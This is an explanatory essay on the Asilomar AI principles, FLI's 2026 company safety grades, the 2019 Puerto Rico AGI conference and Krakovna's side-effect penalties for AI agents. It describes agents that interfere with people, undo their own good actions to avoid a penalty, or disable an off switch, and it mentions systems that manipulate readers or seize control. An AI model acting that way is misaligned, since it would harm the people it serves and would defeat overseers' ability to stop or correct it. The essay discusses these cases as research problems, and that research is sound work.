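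In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, says the drafting was difficult because the guests were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called the principles "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion", and FLI never presented them as a rulebook. By describing them this way, FLI fairly answers the complaint about vagueness but concedes the complaint about enforcement.

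The 2017 conference was held at Asilomar, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those rules into guidelines for research funding. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to both meetings because experts with a stake in a technology decided how society should govern it. They think the AI meeting was worse because companies were by then heavily involved. Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation.

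Blue and Hogan also argue that the guest list excluded the leading critics of AI's present harms, and that the principles draw attention away from those harms. They wrongly put attendance at over 1,000, and they name Meredith Whittaker among the missing critics although she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic of the industry, spoke on the law panel, and the principles on privacy and judicial transparency deal with problems that existed in 2017. But Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender were absent. The 90% figure measures agreement among guests FLI had chosen, and FLI invited public discussion of the principles only after those guests had settled the text.

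Alexander was friendlier to FLI but had a similar doubt about the whole event. He called it a "coming-out party" for AI safety research and praised it for making the subject respectable. One popular talk was about a postdoc who had studied safety in secret and then discovered that his professor was doing the same. Alexander wrote that the conference convinced everyone that everyone else valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

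### How companies measured up in 2026

FLI now grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers, including Russell and David Krueger, gave the grades, and FLI averaged them. The index does not test compliance with the Asilomar principles, but it addresses many of the same issues.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Information sharing |
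|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The chief executives of the top three companies, Dario Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, were at Asilomar, as was Elon Musk, who later founded xAI. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic risks, and the companies did worst on existential safety.

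The findings on pauses reflect the race that Alexander described. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approach specified danger levels. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Hassabis has said he would support one, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

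The same four companies used to ban military uses of their models and now seek defence work. That alone does not breach principle 18, which concerns an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the reviewers still criticized its "questionable military engagements".

These grades are opinions from a panel assembled by FLI, which campaigns for stricter rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told the press that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The changes to the companies' pledges are easier to check than the grades, because the companies publish their safety frameworks. The top three companies scored best on information sharing, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts that steer its models and specifications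 of how the models should behave. This is some of the transparency Hibbard asked for in 2017, though the companies still decide how much to disclose.

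## Puerto Rico 2019: technical safety and disagreement about the goal

FLI devoted its 2019 meeting to AGI partly because other groups were already covering present-day AI. Gronlund also gave a more hopeful reason, that FLI wanted to explore how to design AGI to create the best future, beyond reducing its risks. That required some idea of what a good future would be, so FLI divided the programme into three themes: "destination" (what kind of future to aim for), technical safety (how to build AGI that does what people intend), and strategy (how companies and governments could get there without a reckless race).

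A workshop on January 3 and 4 and the larger conference that followed, ending on January 7, both covered all three themes. At both events, Max Tegmark chaired the destination sessions, Krakovna the technical safety sessions and Anthony Aguirre the strategy sessions. Guests at Asilomar had noticed that they knew few AI researchers in China and Russia. This time the speakers included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tiejun Huang of Peking University, two people from Tencent, and Andrey Ustyuzhanin of Russia's Higher School of Economics.

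Krakovna gave a 15-minute talk in her own workshop session. The next day she joined Jan Leike of DeepMind and Richard Mallah of FLI on a panel about what the "unknown unknowns" of AI safety might be and how researchers could broaden their agendas to cover them. At the main conference she chaired a morning that ended with a debate on whether near-term and long-term safety work complement each other or compete. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), published that June, is about a different event, which she had helped organize partly to bring near-term and long-term researchers together.

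### Two groups of workshop talks

Four of the workshop's seven technical talks were on "human-in-the-loop" approaches, in which people guide a system while it learns, and the other three were on theory. Most public information about the talks comes from the speakers' slides and from *Technical Workshop Summary*, the overview Krueger (2019) gave to the main conference.

Leike spoke about reward modelling, in which a program learns from people's feedback on a system's behaviour to predict what they would approve of, and those predictions serve as the system's reward. This is difficult for tasks that people cannot judge. Amanda Askell of OpenAI began from the claim that human feedback does not scale. Her example was whether a proposed traffic system would be safer and cheaper than the current one, which few people could tell from the plans. In *amplification*, a person splits the question into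 smaller ones, perhaps about accident rates at each junction or the cost of new signals, and AI helpers answer them. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Leike's recursive version of reward modelling also uses AI assistants to help people evaluate harder work. All three methods rely on the person being able to recognize a good answer with help, which is easier than finding one but may still be too hard.

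Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game from Asilomar in which a robot has to learn what the person wants. Eric Drexler of Oxford questioned whether anyone needs an AGI agent. He argued that people want services, which separate systems could provide, each with a bounded task, a time limit and limited resources. One of those services would be designing better AI systems, so rapid self-improvement could still happen without a single agent improving itself. Krueger called this a way of approaching safety problems, not a solution to them. Drexler's talk is an odd fit among the human-in-the-loop talks because it is mainly about what to build.

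Scott Garrabrant of MIRI criticized the reinforcement learning assumption that an agent and its environment interact only through a well-defined interface. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and may be able to reason about and change itself. A theory that treats the agent as separate from its environment is therefore of little use for understanding an agent that can rewrite its own reward.

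Ramana Kumar, who by then worked at DeepMind, was trying to prove that a question-answering system has no incentive to manipulate its readers. A system rewarded for correct predictions could get more reward by publishing predictions that make themselves come true. Stuart Armstrong's design, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so the system cannot gain reward by influencing readers. Kumar had verified such a system down to the machine code but had not yet verified the hardware. In his summary, Krueger asked whether researchers can specify the right properties to prove, which is the validity problem from FLI's 2015 research agenda.

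The session closed with a debate on whether future AGI systems will optimize a single long-term goal. Krueger, the moderator, asked whether such systems would appear even if everyone in rooms like that one agreed that building them was a bad idea. The debate included a long discussion of "inner optimizers", learned systems that pursue a goal of their own that arose in training. The debaters also considered whether companies would profit from AGIs with long-term goals, and whether respect for other agents' autonomy could replace optimization. Krueger listed these topics but didn't record who took which side.

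### Krakovna's measure of side effects

In her own talk, *Measuring side effects* (2019), Krakovna contrasted two robots. One that carries a box across a room does not need to break a vase on the way, so breaking it is a side effect, but one that makes an omelette does need to break eggs. Nobody can list every vase in advance, so she wanted one general penalty to subtract from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

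Here β sets how much side effects matter. If β is 10 and breaking the vase incurs a one-time penalty of 0.5, the robot loses 5 points for breaking it, so it will take a detour that loses only 1 point. If breaking eggs incurs the same penalty but the omelette is worth 50 points, the robot still makes the omelette. The measure can therefore separate necessary from unnecessary damage without a list of either.

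Calculating the penalty takes two choices. The *baseline state* is what the world gets compared with, and the *deviation measure* is how to score the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed a deviation measure based on which states of the world the agent could still bring about. In the version they revised two months after the conference, it is

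d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In a predictable environment without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. The formula goes through every state, asks how much less reachable it is now than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero and cannot cancel a loss elsewhere.

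For example, a room might have four possible states, with the vase intact or broken and the agent on the left or the right. In the baseline, the agent has stayed on the left and the vase is intact.

| State to reach | From the baseline | After crossing and breaking the vase | After walking around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, agent left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase intact, agent right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
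| Vase broken, agent left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase broken, agent right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | | **0.5** | **0** |

If the agent breaks the vase, it can never again reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 2/4. The penalty for walking around the vase is zero, because the agent can always walk back.

Discounting makes reachability also depend on time. A state n steps away has reachability γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ = 0.9, and crossing the room and breaking the vase each take one step, the penalty is 0.0475 for the harmless walk and 0.475 for breaking the vase. The penalty for breaking a vase that the agent could slowly glue back together would fall between the two.

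An older approach penalized an agent for making its starting state unreachable. This penalty is all or nothing, so once a robot has broken an egg and cannot return to the start, the penalty no longer discourages further damage. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect". Under relative reachability, the penalty grows as more states become unreachable. In a room with two vases where the agent's position does not matter, breaking one puts two of four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other raises the penalty to 0.75.

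### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula, because a penalty for side effects can create new bad behaviour. Suppose a person is about to eat some sushi, and the baseline is the starting state, where the sushi is uneaten. Once the person eats it, every state with uneaten sushi becomes unreachable, so the agent is penalised for something the person did. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away. Krakovna called this *interference*. It would be a serious problem in a powerful system, which could have a reason to control people to stop them from using up options.

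An *inaction baseline* fixes this by comparing the world with what it would be like if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in both cases, so there is no penalty. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*. In one example, a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken. After the rescue, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, so with discounting the robot gets a small penalty. To avoid it, the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krueger's example was a robot that fetches someone's notebook from the rain and then pours water on it, because the notebook would otherwise have been wet.

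Krakovna's answer in Puerto Rico was the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the baseline gives the agent no reason to put it back.

She and her colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are small simulations on a grid. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Penalizing the agent for making the starting state unreachable did not help, because every route did that. Relative reachability led the agent to push the box somewhere it could still be moved. But with the starting-state baseline, relative reachability made the agent take the sushi, and with the inaction baseline and discounting, it made the agent put the vase back.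 With the stepwise baseline, the agent passed all three tests.

In a further test in the revised paper, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the ordinary inaction baseline, relative reachability as defined above failed to prevent this, even in the undiscounted form that had passed the other three tests. Penalizing gains in reachability as well as losses did prevent it, but would also discourage an agent from improving anything.

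The exact measure is also impractical outside toy worlds. Computing it requires the reachability of every state from every other state, and a simulator to work out the baseline. A room with 30 objects, each intact or broken, has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and so about 10¹⁸ pairs of states. Krueger told the conference that the measure satisfied all of Krakovna's desired properties but could be "difficult/intractable to compute". Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample of states instead of all of them.

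She ended her slides with other doubts. It is unclear what "doing nothing" means outside a simulation. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing for one step leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that default would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. She also asked whether measuring side effects is useful if an agent can learn to avoid them from human feedback. Her talk, which came just after the session's human-in-the-loop talks, did not settle that question.

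### What her later work changed

Krakovna gave up the stepwise baseline within two years. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes the default outcome once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Closing the door would be a desirable kind of offsetting. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start instead.

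They also justified the measure, which had been somewhat ad hoc, by arguing that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. To prevent interference, it gets credit for a task only if an imaginary agent that had followed the default course could do it too. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in predictable environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability, but they had no such proof for environments with chance events. Richard Ngo, a co-author, said in *What is past, and passing, and to come?* (2020) that he had mostly done engineering and that the paper was Krakovna's "brainchild".

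The practical results were mixed. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network that estimated the future-task reward from samples cut side effects from 3 per attempt to about 1. In the sushi test, the network still interfered in about 5% of attempts, compared with 64% without the baseline.

By 2021, when she spoke to the podcast AXRP, Krakovna considered the choice of baseline an open problem that might have no elegant answer. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the case of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not have done if the system had stayed idle, and a measure based on inaction can't easily separate these benefits from side effects. She had no good solution. She also agreed that a useful measure probably cannot be neutral about human values. This weakens one of the main reasons to use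 such a measure, which is that it might be easier than teaching a system what people want. She set β by starting high and lowering it until the agent did something useful, a method she called ad hoc.

Researchers still use the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a generalization of relative reachability that penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue many different goals. The paper replaces the fixed β with one that adjusts during use and provides guarantees on how often violations occur. However, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on unwanted changes by agents based on language models tests finished systems rather than training them to avoid such changes.

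### What the guests disagreed about

FLI used its participant survey differently in 2019. At Asilomar it had kept the principles that nearly everyone supported. In Puerto Rico it looked for the questions that divided people most and gave each of them a 20- or 30-minute panel on the first afternoon of the main conference:

- Should we build superintelligence?
- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
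- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilization strive for?

A later panel discussed how people could find income, influence, friends and purpose if AGI made them all unemployable. FLI's account gives no survey figures, so "greatest disagreement" could mean an even split on superintelligence or a sizeable minority against it. Still, two years after the Asilomar principles stated that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, a similar crowd was divided over what civilization should aim for.

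These disagreements affect the technical work too. A system that learns what people want has to learn it from somebody, which raises the question of who should be in control again. Krakovna's formula counts all states equally, which seems to avoid the problem, but she acknowledged in her paper that people value some states much more than others and suggested learning the weights from human feedback. People who disagree about what should happen to humans would probably disagree about the weights.

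### Six arguments and a portfolio

Ngo attended the conference and was struck by how much the guests' reasons for caring about AI safety varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted at least six, and held that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

1. **Maximizers are dangerous.** A superintelligent system that maximizes a slightly wrong objective will seize control before anyone can correct it.
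2. **Target loading.** Even with a perfect description of what people want, nobody knows how to make a system actually try to do it.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AI systems built with familiar methods gradually take over the economy, and competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them.
4. **Human safety.** No person or committee has values stable enough to trust with enormous power over very long periods.
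5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** Obedient AI could still give people terrible weapons or help a dictatorship last indefinitely.
6. **Large impacts.** AGI will change the world so much that trying to steer it is worthwhile, even if nobody knows the details.

Krakovna's side-effects research mainly addresses the danger from maximizers. She told AXRP that many catastrophes, such as a system turning the Earth into paperclips, can be seen as side effects of pursuing some other goal. A penalty on side effects would do little to stop a dictator, who could set the penalty to zero.

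Ngo thought the variety was weak evidence against the arguments, because people in a field who keep the same conclusion while their reasons change may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. He also offered an innocent explanation, which he credited to Beth Barnes. In the 1930s someone could reasonably have worried that nuclear weapons would go off by accident, that governments would use them on purpose, or that they would destabilize politics, even though the technology did not exist yet. He concluded that the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing". The categories are his own and he did not count how many guests held each view, so his post is good evidence that the reasons varied, but not of which was most common.

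Seventeen months before the conference, Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that since nobody knows how advanced AI will work, research teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions turn out to be right. Researchers who expect future systems to closely resemble current ones run experiments on today's systems, and those who do not tend to prefer theory. Other assumptions concern whether to define a concept such as harm directly or have a system learn it from data, and whether to build one unified agent or many separate parts. She called MIRI's work controversial but worth having because nobody else was making the same bets. She wanted more people to study modular systems, which Drexler had mostly been doing alone, and she wanted more abstract work on what a side effect is.

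The workshop programme fits this scheme quite well. Leike's talk was about learning from data, Garrabrant's was about theory, Drexler's was about modular systems, and hers was about the abstract work on side effects that she had asked for. There is no sign that she chose the talks to fit the scheme, and anyone inviting seven speakers from the main safety groups of the time would have had a similar mix.

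Her argument for pursuing many methods is compatible with Ngo's worry that researchers have many different reasons for working on safety. But a portfolio of methods works only if the people running it can tell which methods are failing, and researchers who disagree about what the danger is will also disagree about that.

### The two institutions in 2025

Krakovna later co-wrote Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) with Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and others. Shah, Dragan and Dafoe had all spoken in Puerto Rico. The paper assumes that AGI will come from roughly the current methods of machine learning, which puts it at the high-resemblance end of her 2017 scale. Its first defence against a model pursuing the wrong goals is to train the model with feedback from people who have AI help in judging its work, an idea close to Askell's and Leike's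 talks. Its second is monitoring and access controls, in case the training fails. The paper also covers deliberate misuse, but leaves aside most of the wider social questions from the destination sessions.

FLI has since taken a side on whether to build superintelligence. It called for a ban in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both spoke at the 2019 conference, signed it. FLI did not specify who would decide whether its conditions for lifting the ban had been met, so the question of who should be in control is still open.
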